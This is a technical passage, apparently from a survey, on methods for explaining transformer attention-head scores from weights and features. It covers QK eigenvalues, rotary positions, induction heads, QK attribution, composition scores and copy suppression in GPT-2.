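Eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues lower this score. The post reports that 33 of 64 eigenvalues of W_sym are negative and presents this as a sign that the head's self-avoidance has a structural basis.

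But nearly every head has as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones, whatever it has learned. To see why, write a = W_Q x and b = W_K x, each a list of 64 numbers. The same score is then

a · b = ¼‖a + b‖² − ¼‖a − b‖²

The first term contributes 64 squares with a plus sign and the second contributes 64 with a minus sign. By Sylvester's law of inertia, every way of writing such an expression as a sum of independent squares has the same number of plus signs and the same number of minus signs. Writing it in terms of the eigenvectors is one of these ways, so W_sym has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues, and the remaining 640 are zero.

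The argument requires the 128 numbers in a and b to vary independently, which they do for almost any choice of W_Q and W_K in a space of 768 dimensions. For example, it fails if W_Q and W_K are equal, because a − b is then always zero and no eigenvalue is negative. O'Desky proved the general theorem and found equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues in all 9,512 heads in the fourteen models.

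The number of negative eigenvalues is a poor guide to what a head does because it ignores their size. For example, if a head has d = 1 and a residual stream of two numbers, with W_Q = (1, 0) and W_K = (1, 0.1), the eigenvalues of W_sym are about 1.0025 and −0.0025. Half of them are negative, but the head strongly favours matching tokens and suppresses almost nothing.

W_QK has rank 64, but adding its transpose doubles the rank to 128. As O'Desky explains, the post's figure of 33 negative eigenvalues out of 64 covers only the 64 with the largest magnitudes. The theorem does not determine how many of those are negative, but 33 is unremarkable. Reversing the sign of W_Q reverses the sign of every eigenvalue, and random weights are equally likely to have either sign, so a random head would have 32 negative eigenvalues among those 64 on average.

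### What would support the eigenvalue explanation

Negative eigenvalues can still be part of the explanation. Suppose "red" and "blue" have vectors x and y, and each gives the other a higher score than it gives itself. Then the following quantity must be positive:

S(x, y) + S(y, x) − S(x, x) − S(y, y) = −(x − y)ᵀ W_sym (x − y) / √d

The difference between the two tokens must project strongly enough onto eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues to outweigh its projection onto those with positive eigenvalues. The left side is also a shuffled-pair comparison, so bias terms cannot affect it.

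For example, a head could have eigenvalues 1, −1 and −1. In the coordinates of its eigenvectors, "red" is (2, 1, 0) and "blue" is (2, 0, 1), where the first number represents being a colour and the other two represent which colour it is. Ignoring √d again, "red" scores 2 × 2 = 4 with "blue" but 4 − 1 = 3 with itself. Both scores include 4 because both tokens are colours, but "red" loses 1 with itself because the two tokens are the same colour.

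One could therefore compute (x − y)ᵀ W_sym (x − y) for head 1.5 over many pairs of related tokens. If the explanation is right, most of the values should be negative, and fewer should be negative for other heads and for random matrices. The post does not report such a test.

The sizes of the eigenvalues are also more informative than their number. For each head in GPT-2 small, Li measured the positive eigenvalues' share of the total size of W_QK's eigenvalues. Across heads, this share had a correlation of 0.96 with how strongly tokens favoured themselves in the embedding interaction matrix. But sizes alone would not single out head 1.5 either, since O'Desky classed 29% of the model's heads as leaning towards negative eigenvalues. O'Desky also cautions that such measures do not identify what a head computes.

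The post's final experiment multiplied the negative eigenvalues by a factor α and recomputed the scores. Tokens' scores with themselves rose as α was lowered from 1.1 to 0 to −0.5, which the author describes as direct causal control over self-attention. In the invented example, the score of "red" with itself becomes 4 − α, so it rises from 2.9 to 4 to 4.5. Lowering α would have this effect in any head, because a token's score with itself is always a positive part minus α times another positive part.

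The experiment also never ran GPT-2 with the edited matrix, so it could not show a change in the model's behaviour. Its more informative result is that related tokens kept their high scores as α changed, which does not follow from the algebra. This suggests that head 1.5 finds related tokens mainly through its positive eigenvalues. The embedding map gives good evidence for which token pairs the head favours on simple word lists, but confirming the proposed cause requires the projection test and an edit to the running model.

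### Explaining first-layer attention from the weights

A head in the first layer reads only a token embedding e and a position embedding p, so researchers can describe its input exactly. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* uses this to account for all the attention scores in GPT-2 small's first layer. The paper is about detokenization, the process of combining fragments such as "Liber" and "tarian" into a representation of a whole word.

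Layer normalisation divides each input by its standard deviation σ, and its fixed parts can be folded into the weights. Writing W for the folded W_QK and b for the folded query bias, and leaving out the division by √d, the score from position i to position j is

(e_iᵀ W e_j + p_iᵀ W p_j + p_iᵀ W e_j + e_iᵀ W p_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (b · e_j + b · p_j) / σ_j

The first term compares the two tokens, and the second compares their positions. The next two compare a token with a position. The last two depend only on the key, so they give some tokens and positions higher attention scores for every query.

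The token comparison finds many plausible fragments. For the query "iens", head 0.7 gives its highest score to "sap", which completes "sapiens", and its second highest to "Al", which completes "Aliens". For "Jackson", the four highest-scoring keys are forms of "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael".

To go beyond examples, the paper used the AUROC to compare these scores with how often one token follows another in a large collection of web text. The AUROC is roughly the chance that a token drawn from those that precede the query in the text scores higher than one drawn at random from the vocabulary. A value of 0.5 means no relation. The paper computed the AUROC for each query separately, because softmax normalizes each query's scores separately, and averaged the results.

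| Head in the first layer | AUROC |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 0.81 |
| 6 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.29 |

The forum analysis of the same layer reached similar conclusions by inspecting the scores. It described heads 3, 4, 6 and 7 as completing words, and heads 1, 5 and 10 as attending to copies of the current token. But it found the least structure in head 11, which has the second-highest AUROC.

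Some of head 7's AUROC of 0.88 may come from a general preference for common tokens, since these precede many different words. In the forum analysis, the head's token comparison favoured " in" for every query, with an average score of 15.2. The bias terms more than cancelled such preferences, but the AUROC leaves those terms out. Comparing each query with the tokens that precede some other word would show how much of the result depends on matching a word to its own preceding tokens.

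Word fragments have to be close together as well as related. In most heads, the key-position term rises steadily through the text, so it favours recent tokens. The position comparison fluctuates more but also favours nearby positions. In the paper, applying softmax to the sum of these two terms put nearly all the weight on the last few tokens.

The researchers then compared this prediction with real attention from position 500 in web text. The prediction matched head 7 well but failed for head 1, where position 500 mostly attended to itself. Head 1's token comparison gives identical tokens such high scores that they outweigh the preference for nearby positions. Adding up only some of the terms can therefore give the wrong pattern, even if each term is exact.

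The researchers removed each term and measured how much the attention changed. The two terms that mix tokens with positions mattered less than the other four. The key-token term mattered a lot, and in head 7 it favours rare tokens (its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68).

The analysis also partly explains why heads attend to the first token. GPT-2's first position embedding has an unusually large variance, so layer normalisation divides scores for that position by a larger number. If the score before division is negative, this brings it closer to zero and increases attention to the position. For example, a score of −60 becomes −20 when divided by 3 but stays at −60 when divided by 1. A test that ignored layer normalisation would miss this effect.

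These results explain why certain heads look for nearby fragments that fit together, but not how the model avoids joining fragments to words that are already complete, which the paper leaves for future work. The exact decomposition applies only to the first layer. For later layers, researchers can replace token embeddings with features, as in a method on the Transformer Circuits Thread that breaks attention scores down by pairs of features.

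### Rotary positions

Most recent models compute attention scores differently from GPT-2. For example, a 30-billion-parameter model from November 2026, listed in Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*, uses rotary positions, grouped-query attention and query-key normalisation. All three are common, and each requires a change to the embedding test.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) adds no position vector to the residual stream. It divides the numbers in each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026) describes it as the most common scheme for models with standard or grouped-query attention. The dot product of two rotated vectors depends on the distance Δ between the tokens. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) writes it as

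Σ_i [a_i cos(θ_i Δ) + b_i sin(θ_i Δ)]

The numbers a_i and b_i depend on the two tokens, and θ_i is the speed at which pair i rotates. The fastest pairs usually turn by one radian per token, while the slowest barely turn over thousands of tokens.

The plain matrix E W_QK Eᵀ gives the scores at distance zero, where every sine is zero. Suppose two tokens have b = 3 for one pair of dimensions with θ = 1, and all their other coefficients are zero. Their score is 0 at distance 0, about 2.5 at distance 1 and about −2.3 at distance 4. The plain matrix contains only the 0, so it doesn't show that the same key scores much higher one token back than four tokens back.

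Previous-token heads can depend heavily on these sine terms. In each of the three rotary models Li tested, removing these terms from a previous-token head chosen in advance eliminated induction.

The remedy is to compute a separate matrix for each distance that the claim covers:

S_Δ = E W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K Eᵀ / √d

Here R(Δ) is the rotation for that distance. To predict an attention pattern, a researcher has to take each key's score from the matrix for that key's distance from the query, then apply softmax. The Pythia models rotate only a quarter of each head's dimensions, so the part of the score that comes from the other dimensions does not change with distance.

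The choice of tokens hardly affects where some heads look. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) studied heads that attend at a fixed distance. In three such heads in Gemma-7B's first layer, one or two directions described the queries and keys almost completely. Nearly every token then produces a similar query and key, so a token-by-token map would show little. Two fixed-distance heads in Qwen2.5-7B needed 59 to 73 directions, so similar queries and keys are not always the cause of the pattern.

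Swapping keys between positions can help decide whether a token map is worth computing. *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads* (2026) calls a head positional if its scores stay with the positions after the swap, and symbolic if they move with the keys. The map is most useful for symbolic heads. This test requires running the model on chosen inputs, so it supplements the weight analysis.

### Shared keys and normalised queries

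In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix, which saves memory. Raschka's *Attention Mechanism Distribution* lists this design or a close variant in 96 of 138 models. Mistral Small 24B, one of the models O'Desky examined, has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 pairs of key and value matrices.

The test still works if the researcher computes a separate W_QK for each query head, using that head's own W_Q and the shared W_K. Heads in the same group are not independent comparisons, because they may all favour a token that the shared W_K makes stand out. Heads from other groups are better controls. Editing the shared W_K would also change every head in the group. *Spectral Query-Key Product Weight Steering for Training-Free VLM Hallucination Mitigation* (2026) avoids this by changing only the query weights.

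Query-key normalisation rescales each query and key to a standard size before the model takes their dot product. Without learned scaling factors, the score is proportional to

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) / (‖W_Q x‖ ‖W_K y‖)

Dividing the scores in a row by the query's length does not change their ranking, because all of them share the same query, but it can make the attention more or less concentrated. Dividing each score by its key's length can reverse the ranking, because keys differ in length. For example, if the query is (1, 0), the keys (1, 0) and (6, 8) have dot products of 1 and 6. Scaling both keys to length 1 changes the scores to 1 and 0.6.

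A researcher therefore has to compute the query and key for every token, normalise them and apply any learned scaling factors before taking the dot products. In a model with rotary positions, the rotation usually comes after the normalisation. Normalisation also makes the eigenvalues of W_QK harder to interpret, because they describe the scores before the division by key length. They can still show the sign of a token's score with itself if there are no learned scaling factors, but they no longer determine which key scores highest.

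## Explaining attention when the inputs come from earlier layers

A head in the middle of a model reads a residual stream that every earlier head and MLP has added to. Some of what they added came from other positions. For example, the vector at "Sally" may encode that the previous word was "Aunt", which the embedding of "Sally" does not contain. A researcher can therefore compute a correct table of token pairs from W_QK and still learn nothing about where such a head attends.

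The embedding interaction test requires a list of token pairs that should score highly. No such list exists for induction heads, for example, because they continue repeated sequences even when the tokens are random.

### Query, key and value composition

Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition. In query and key composition, an earlier head's output changes a later head's query or keys, and so changes where the later head attends. In value composition, the earlier head's output changes what information the later head moves. In the IOI circuit, the name movers' queries, the induction heads' keys and the S-inhibition heads' values all depend on earlier heads.

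Value composition is the easiest to analyse. If one head moves information from position j to position k, and a later head moves it from k to q, the two act like a single head. Its OV matrix is the product of their OV matrices, and its attention pattern is the product of their patterns. Query and key composition don't reduce to a single head in this way, because the earlier head's output goes into the later head's attention scores.

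Suppose the stream at position k is e_k + h_k, where e_k is the token's embedding and h_k is what an earlier head wrote there. If the query comes from the embedding e_q, the score (leaving out the division by √d) is

e_qᵀ W_QK (e_k + h_k) = e_qᵀ W_QK e_k + e_qᵀ W_QK h_k

The embedding interaction test computes only e_qᵀ W_QK e_k. In an induction head, the term with h_k does most of the work.

### The induction mechanism step by step

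Suppose a model reads the text "Aunt Sally saw Aunt" and its residual stream has six numbers at each word. The first three record which word it is, and the last three start at zero. A previous-token head in the first layer attends from each word to the one before it and copies the earlier word's first three numbers into the current word's last three. For simplicity, the head writes nothing at the first word.

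The W_QK of an induction head in the second layer compares the query's first three numbers with the key's last three and multiplies the result by 5. The query at the final "Aunt" is (1, 0, 0).

| Position | Current word | Previous word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Aunt" | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| "Sally" | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 5 |
| "saw" | (0, 0, 1) | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| "Aunt" | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |

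After softmax, "Sally" has a weight of 148.4 / 151.4, or 0.98. The induction head's OV circuit copies the first three numbers from that position, which raises the logit of "Sally". Without the previous-token head, all four scores would be 0 and every position would get a weight of 0.25.

If this account is right, the matrix that links the later head's query to the earlier head's output, W_Eᵀ W_QK W_OV W_E, should give matching tokens high scores, and the induction head's own OV circuit should copy. Elhage and colleagues tested both predictions in a two-layer model without MLPs, using the eigenvalue summary described earlier for copying. For every induction head, the eigenvalues of both matrices were strongly positive. They had picked these heads partly for their large key composition, but this didn't guarantee the result, because a large product of matrices can have eigenvalues of either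 sign.

They also ran the model on a random sequence repeated three times, and the heads attended as predicted. That result supports the claim about what the heads do more than the claim about how they do it. Models that add position embeddings to the residual stream, such as GPT-2, can implement an induction head in a second way that could produce the same attention pattern.

### Splitting a score into pairs of features

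A deep model has far too many paths between heads to list them all. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoid this by describing the stream by the features it contains, whichever components wrote them. Their method, QK attribution, uses sparse autoencoders trained on the residual stream at each layer. At the query and key positions, the stream is

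x_q = Σ_i a_i f_i + b + r_q

x_k = Σ_j c_j f_j + b + r_k

Here f_i is the direction of feature i, a_i and c_j are the features' activations at the two positions, b is a constant bias, and r is the error, meaning the part of the stream that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Multiplying out gives the score:

x_qᵀ W_QK x_k = Σ_i Σ_j a_i c_j (f_iᵀ W_QK f_j) + terms containing b or r

The expansion is exact, and researchers can sort its terms by size. f_iᵀ W_QK f_j depends only on the weights and the features, so researchers can compute it in advance for every pair, as *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) points out. In that paper's example, one pair of features interacts much more strongly than any other pair active at the two positions.

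In this invented example with two features on each side, the prompt contains "Aunt Mary Sue" and ends with "Aunt Mary", and the head attends from the last "Mary" to "Sue". Each cell is the product of the two activations and the interaction between the features.

| Query feature (activation) | Key: "token after Mary" (2) | Key: "name of an aunt or uncle" (1) |
|---|---|---|
| "current token is Mary" (2) | 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 | 2 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.2 |
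| "name of an aunt or uncle" (3) | 3 × 2 × 0 = 0 | 3 × 1 × 0.5 = 1.5 |

The four terms add up to 5.7. If the head's actual score is 6.5, the bias and error terms account for the other 0.8. Removing the aunt-or-uncle feature from the key would lower the score by 0.2 + 1.5 = 1.7.

Kamath and colleagues found this structure on a real prompt of this kind in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. "Mary" matched "token after Mary", the aunt-or-uncle features matched each other, and the cross terms were weak. A head that compared only one direction in the query with one direction in the key could not produce this table, because both matches would come with sizeable cross terms. They also found that the query-side bias interacted with general name features, so these heads tended to attend to names whatever the query was.

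### Testing the feature pairs

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". An earlier version of Anthropic's method held attention patterns fixed, so it showed that the predicted "Sally" came from the first "Sally" but didn't explain why the model attended there. Kamath and colleagues calculated how much each head contributed to the link between the two positions, then applied QK attribution to the heads responsible. The attention scores came from two kinds of match, one for names in general and one for the names of aunts and uncles.

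To test this, they chose the heads that contributed most, about 3% to 10% of all heads. They scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" down and then below zero, but only in these heads' QK circuits. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead. Since the edit left the heads' value vectors unchanged, it affected the prediction by changing where the heads attended. This is much more specific than ablating the heads, which would also have removed their outputs.

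They probably had to edit so many heads because later heads compensated. When they froze the other heads' attention patterns, editing fewer than half as many heads was enough. The analysis also leaves out position, so it would not explain how the model chooses the more recently mentioned of two aunts.

Attribution also explained the previous-token step more specifically. The heads that moved information from "Aunt" to "Sally" had high scores mainly because a "first name" feature in the query matched a "title preceding name" feature in the key. Calling them "previous-token heads" would therefore be an incomplete description, at least on this prompt.

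In the multiple-choice case, the question is in which year World War II ended, and the model picks option B, 1945. The heads that carried "B" to the answer had high attention scores at that option because "correct answer" features there interacted with the query-side bias and with a query feature for being about to answer a multiple-choice question. Kamath and colleagues tested this by lowering the "correct answer" features on B and raising them on A or C, which changed the model's answer. This supports the claim that these features help select the option. How the model recognised 1945 as correct remained partly unexplained because error terms hid the inputs from other positions.

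Sometimes two answers differ because different heads are active. The model answers yes when asked whether a banana is yellow and no when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" contribute to both answers, but through different heads. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and the other when it does not. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in these heads' queries changed the answer from yes to no.

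### Limits of QK attribution

Like the embedding interaction test, the method explains attention scores, but attention weights also depend on the scores of competing positions. A researcher can compute tables for those positions too, though Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to identify the important ones.

The error terms are a more basic problem. The sum is exact only because they account for everything the autoencoder missed, and a large error term doesn't show what the head responded to. The labels also depend on the set of features. Another autoencoder might split "name of an aunt or uncle" into several narrower features, which would spread one large term over many small ones.

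Some alternatives avoid a general feature dictionary. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) finds the directions in a head's queries and keys that carry a chosen feature, and shows how much of the score remains unexplained. The paper checked the method on specially trained heads and intervened on the directions it found. The researcher has to choose the feature in advance. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weight matrices into simple parts, which often span several heads, and looks for pairs of query and key parts that interact. In a small language model, one such pair responds to "it" followed by a form of "to be".

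### Two heads examined with HeadVis

Attributions describe one pair of positions at a time, so they don't show what a head does across many texts. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool that combines attributions with attention patterns from a large set of texts. The paper applies the tool to four heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku, including one that tracks line width and one that helps select answers.

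The poetry induction head attends to text that rhymes. In one example, it attends from the end of "gleam" to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" has not occurred before. A literal induction head would match "current token is X" with "token after X". This head instead matches a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. As in literal induction, the OV circuit reads a line break and raises the logit of a line break, so the inexact matching is all in the QK circuit.

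A common test for induction heads measures how much a head attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current token. This test counts only exact repeats, so it would underrate this head. The attributions explain the attention to "dream" well, but Luger and colleagues did not test this explanation by changing the features.

They studied one head in more depth, which attends mostly between names of places and people. From "Madrid", it attended to Messi instead of Modrić, who played for Real Madrid. This suggested that the head attends to whatever does not belong, a behaviour they call same-set suppression. To test this, they wrote 185 sentences that each named five cities and said all five were in one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any other. A head that ignored where the cities were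 would have done this about 20% of the time.

They then compared the head's query vectors for countries with its key vectors for cities, after subtracting each group's average. The cosine similarity averaged −0.47 between a country and its own cities, and +0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, before the head's matrices acted on it, a country and its own cities had a similarity of +0.17. W_Q and W_K therefore turn a weak positive similarity into a strong negative one. The foreign city gets the attention mainly because the head lowers the scores of the other four cities, and softmax makes the attention weights sum to 1.

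Ordinary text was harder to explain. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh". In the QK attribution, the largest contribution came from an Ivory Coast feature in the query and a Zambian feature in the key. An earlier head had attended from "a" to the name of a Zambian nonprofit, Chikumbuso, and written Zambian features at "a". This is key composition, which can't be found in a table of token pairs.

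When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08, and with "Lusaka", Zambia's capital, it fell to 0.10. The median for 51 other African countries was 0.27, so a different country usually restored some of the attention but far from all of it. Something specific to Ivory Coast must also matter. The swap changed only the query side, so removing the Zambian features at "a" would have tested the claim about the earlier head more directly.

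Luger and colleagues think same-set suppression is only part of what the head does. Some of the texts where the head was most active had nothing to do with places, and others mentioned places from a single region, with no odd one out.

### Finding connections in the weights

In the "Ivory" example, the researchers found the earlier head by looking at attention patterns on one passage. Weights can suggest such connections without any text. Elhage and colleagues' composition score measures how strongly a later head could read what an earlier one writes. For query composition it is

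‖W_QKᵀ W_OV‖ / (‖W_QK‖ ‖W_OV‖)

where W_OV belongs to the earlier head and ‖W‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For keys, the numerator uses W_QK without the transpose.

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, found this score too noisy in GPT-2 small. Pairs of heads known to interact did not reliably score higher than random pairs. They therefore used the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple components, each reading one direction and writing another:

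W = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

The singular value σ_i is the component's strength, and the directions u_i are perpendicular to each other, as are the v_i. Suppose an earlier head writes in two directions with strengths 10 and 1, and a later head reads only the weaker one. The composition score is 1/√101, or about 0.10, for the whole matrix and 1 for the weaker component alone. A whole-matrix score can therefore be low even when the later head reads one component perfectly, because the earlier head writes more strongly in a direction the later head doesn't read.

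In the real model, one component of S-inhibition head 8.6 had a composition score with name mover 9.9 that was five standard deviations above the average for that head's components. Merullo and colleagues tested such components by removing them from the weights one at a time and measuring how much more 9.9 attended to the indirect object than to the subject. Removing a head's highest-scoring component usually reduced this difference by 7% to 14%, but it had little effect for head 7.3.

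A better control was to keep one component in each S-inhibition head and remove the rest. Keeping the components with the highest composition scores reduced the difference in attention from about 0.7 to 0.3, while keeping each head's strongest component reduced it to 0.04. The composition score therefore provided information that the components' strength alone did not.

Scaling a single component also showed that its signal is about position in the list. Scaling it in one direction made head 9.9 attend less to the first name, and scaling it in the other made the head attend less to the second, whichever name was the subject. Components from random heads did not have this effect. In a task where the model had to name the item missing from a list, choosing the scaling to suit the right answer raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three items. The researchers had to know the answer to choose the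 scaling, so the result is evidence of causation and not a practical improvement.

Merullo and colleagues found such components for query and value composition but not for key composition between previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5, possibly because an induction head needs the identity of the previous token, and distinguishing 50,000 tokens takes many directions. The method is also better at finding which heads are connected than at finding what each head does. It revealed a strong connection from head 8.3 to head 9.9, and further tests ruled out some explanations of what 8.3 does, but adding 8.3's signal changed 9.9's attention inconsistently.

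### Tracing circuits with singular vectors

The decomposition can also be applied to W_QK on a particular prompt. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, write a head's score as

Σ_i σ_i (x_q · u_i)(v_i · x_k)

GPT-2 small has 64 such terms per head. Franco and Crovella discard the largest set of terms whose sum is zero or less. If the terms were 5, 3, 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1, they would keep 5 and 3. Usually 20 or fewer terms remained, and often only two or three. This was also true of ordinary text.

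The number of terms fits what the heads are thought to do. Previous-token head 4.11 mostly used one term, while duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, as expected for a head that has to compare whole tokens.

To trace a circuit, they project the output of every earlier head onto the directions that remain, keep the heads that contribute most, and repeat the process from those heads. Starting from the three name movers on 256 IOI prompts, and keeping only the most frequent links, they recovered 69% of the heads in the published circuit, but only 52% of the heads they found were in that circuit. The others could be mistakes, or heads that the original study missed.

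They therefore also tested the links by intervention. Removing the signal along a link nearly always lowered the logit difference, and strengthening the signal raised it. As a control, they used the same number of randomly chosen singular vectors from the later head, though this doesn't necessarily match the size of the change. The interventions usually changed the length of the residual stream by less than 1%, so general damage is an unlikely explanation.

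The algebra doesn't guarantee that singular vectors represent anything meaningful, since they must be perpendicular even if the model's features are not. In *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) prove that singular vectors and features align under certain conditions, and confirm predictions of this theory in GPT-2 and Pythia. Several features can align with singular vectors at once only if the features are nearly perpendicular to each other.

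In *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (2025), Franco and Crovella tried to account for competition between keys by subtracting the average score of the other positions from the score of the attended one. This keeps the calculation linear, but the same result can correspond to very different attention weights. If the attended position scores 6 and the others score 1 and 2, the result is 4.5 and the attention weight is 0.98. If the others score 6 and −3, the result is still 4.5, but the weight is only 0.5.

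ACC++, the follow-up method in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026), uses the real softmax. It treats each combination of an earlier component and a singular direction as a possible signal. It estimates how much each signal raises the attention weight, then removes the most important ones until the weight falls below a threshold. Repeating this for earlier heads traces a circuit from one ordinary run of the model, without patching or a corrupted prompt. ACC++ also works in models with rotary positions, where Merullo and colleagues could not compute query and key composition.

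On IOI, the new circuits averaged 154 connections in GPT-2 small, compared with 639 for the previous version, and 215 in Gemma-2 2B, compared with 7,086. A smaller circuit is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate. Franco and colleagues also found that the circuits overlapped heavily with published ones and that removing the signals often affected performance on IOI.

They then had a language model describe each signal and tested whether the description fitted texts with a strong signal better than random texts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B. The test sets a low bar, since a description only has to do better than chance. The method also does not explain how an MLP produces a signal.

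When the indirect object was the second of the two names, head 9.9 found it through a signal described as "second item in a parallel pair". When it was the first, the head received different signals, described as more general cues about sentence structure. The head moves the right name in both cases, so the claim about its role holds for both, but a claim about how it finds the name needs to specify which name order it covers.

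### Measuring shared directions

The composition score gives more weight to directions in which the matrices are strong. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, propose a measure that ignores strength. Each GPT-2 head writes into a 64-dimensional part of the residual stream, and its query, key and value matrices each read from another. If U and U′ hold perpendicular directions of length 1 that span two such subspaces, the projection kernel is

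PK = ‖Uᵀ U′‖² = Σ_i cos² θ_i

The angles θ_i measure how closely the subspaces line up, direction by direction. The result is 0 if the subspaces are perpendicular and 64 if they are identical. If they share exactly ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular, it is 10. For random 64-dimensional subspaces in 768 dimensions, it averages 64²/768, or about 5.3.

In a two-layer model, the projection kernel linked both main previous-token heads to the strongest induction head, while the composition score clearly showed only one of these links. For GPT-2 small, Yamagiwa and colleagues ranked pairs of heads by each measure and checked how well the top pairs picked out heads with a known role, mostly from the IOI circuit. The table shows the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect. Since 36 of the 144 heads had such a role, a random ranking would score about 0.25.

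| What the later head reads with | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Query matrix | 0.446 | 0.227 |
| Key matrix | 0.451 | 0.352 |
| Value matrix | 0.289 | 0.215 |

The projection kernel did better in all three cases and had the best average in two other small models. For value matrices in GPT-2 small, however, a different similarity measure scored 0.428. The test checks only whether the heads have known roles, not whether the two heads in a pair communicate. Some links in the published circuit had low scores, including those from duplicate-token heads to the keys of S-inhibition heads.

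The measure did lead Yamagiwa and colleagues to discover that in head 4.7, each position mostly attends to itself. They noticed the head because its weights shared directions with an unusually large number of other heads, but they had to run the model to learn what it attends to. They leave open what the head adds to information that the residual stream would carry forward anyway.

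## Measuring how much of a head's behaviour an explanation covers

An explanation can be correct and still leave out most of what a head does. In the successor head studied by Gould and colleagues, for example, succession accounted for only 38.2% of the head's usefulness on ordinary text. To measure coverage, researchers delete everything in a head except what the explanation covers and check how much of the head's effect on the model's predictions remains.

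### Copy suppression in head 10.7

McDougall and colleagues applied this test to head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, which they write as L10H7. In the IOI circuit, this head is one of the negative name movers. They claim that its main role across the model's training text is copy suppression, which has three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that already occurs in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
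2. Head 10.7 attends to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other continuations, such as "war", more probable.

This explains why the head works against the right answer in IOI, where the name movers have already predicted "John". On ordinary text, the copied word is often wrong, and suppressing it improves the model's predictions on average.

McDougall and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies the residual stream at an intermediate layer by the unembedding matrix, to find out what earlier components predict. They sampled from the 5% of positions where the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. In 80% of the sample, the same token from the text met three conditions: it was among the ten most likely predictions before the head acted, the two tokens the head attended to most, and the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered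 most. This is good evidence about the positions where the head helps most, but not about the other 95%.

### Evidence from the weights

If head 10.7 suppresses the tokens it attends to, the diagonal entries of its token-to-token OV matrix should be strongly negative. Using effective embeddings, McDougall and colleagues found that 84.70% of tokens were among the ten that the head would suppress most when attending to them. Many of the exceptions were function words such as "of" and "the".

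They checked this on real text by collecting cases where the head put more than 10% of its attention on a token. In 78.24% of them, that token was among the ten tokens that the vector from its position suppressed most. In 42% of the cases, it was in the top ten but not first, and the most suppressed token was usually a close relative, such as "prison" when the head attended to "prisons". The head therefore seems to suppress a word together with its variants.

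The claim about attention is that the head responds to a predicted token. To represent a prediction, McDougall and colleagues used the token's unembedding vector as the query, with effective embeddings as the keys:

W_U W_QK MLP₀(W_E)

In 95.72% of rows, the diagonal entry was the largest. A query that represents only the prediction "love" would therefore score "love" above every other token in the vocabulary.

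This result alone could be misleading, because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. A head that attends to copies of the current token might also pass the test, because the query and key vectors are similar. McDougall and colleagues therefore repeated the test with queries that represent the current token. The table shows the median rank of the matching key, where 1 is best, for head 10.7 and for duplicate-token head 3.0.

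| Head | Query represents a predicted token | Query represents the current token |
|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | 1 | about 80 |
| 3.0 | about 1,900 | 2 |

The two heads show opposite patterns, so head 10.7 is not just matching similar vectors.

### Deleting everything except copy suppression

The weights show that head 10.7 can suppress predicted tokens, but not how much of its behaviour is suppression. McDougall and colleagues measured this with a copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), which restricts the head in two ways.

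The OV restriction keeps only the part of the vector moved from each position that lies along the unembedding direction of the token there, and only if that part lowers the token's logit. The QK restriction keeps vectors only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model predicts most strongly at the current position, and replaces the others with their averages. In the example, both restrictions would keep the part of the vector from "love" that lowers the logit of "love".

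The researchers compared the model's original predictions π with its predictions π′ under an ablation, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(π‖π′) = Σ_t π(t) ln(π(t) / π′(t))

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and the result is zero if the predictions are identical. They averaged it over a large sample of web text, both for the preserving ablation (D_CSPA) and for an ablation that replaces the head's whole direct effect on the output with its average (D_MA). The share of the effect explained is

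1 − D_CSPA / D_MA

For example, if removing the head's effect gives a divergence of 0.10, and an ablation that preserves only the explained behaviour gives 0.02, the explanation covers 80% of the effect.

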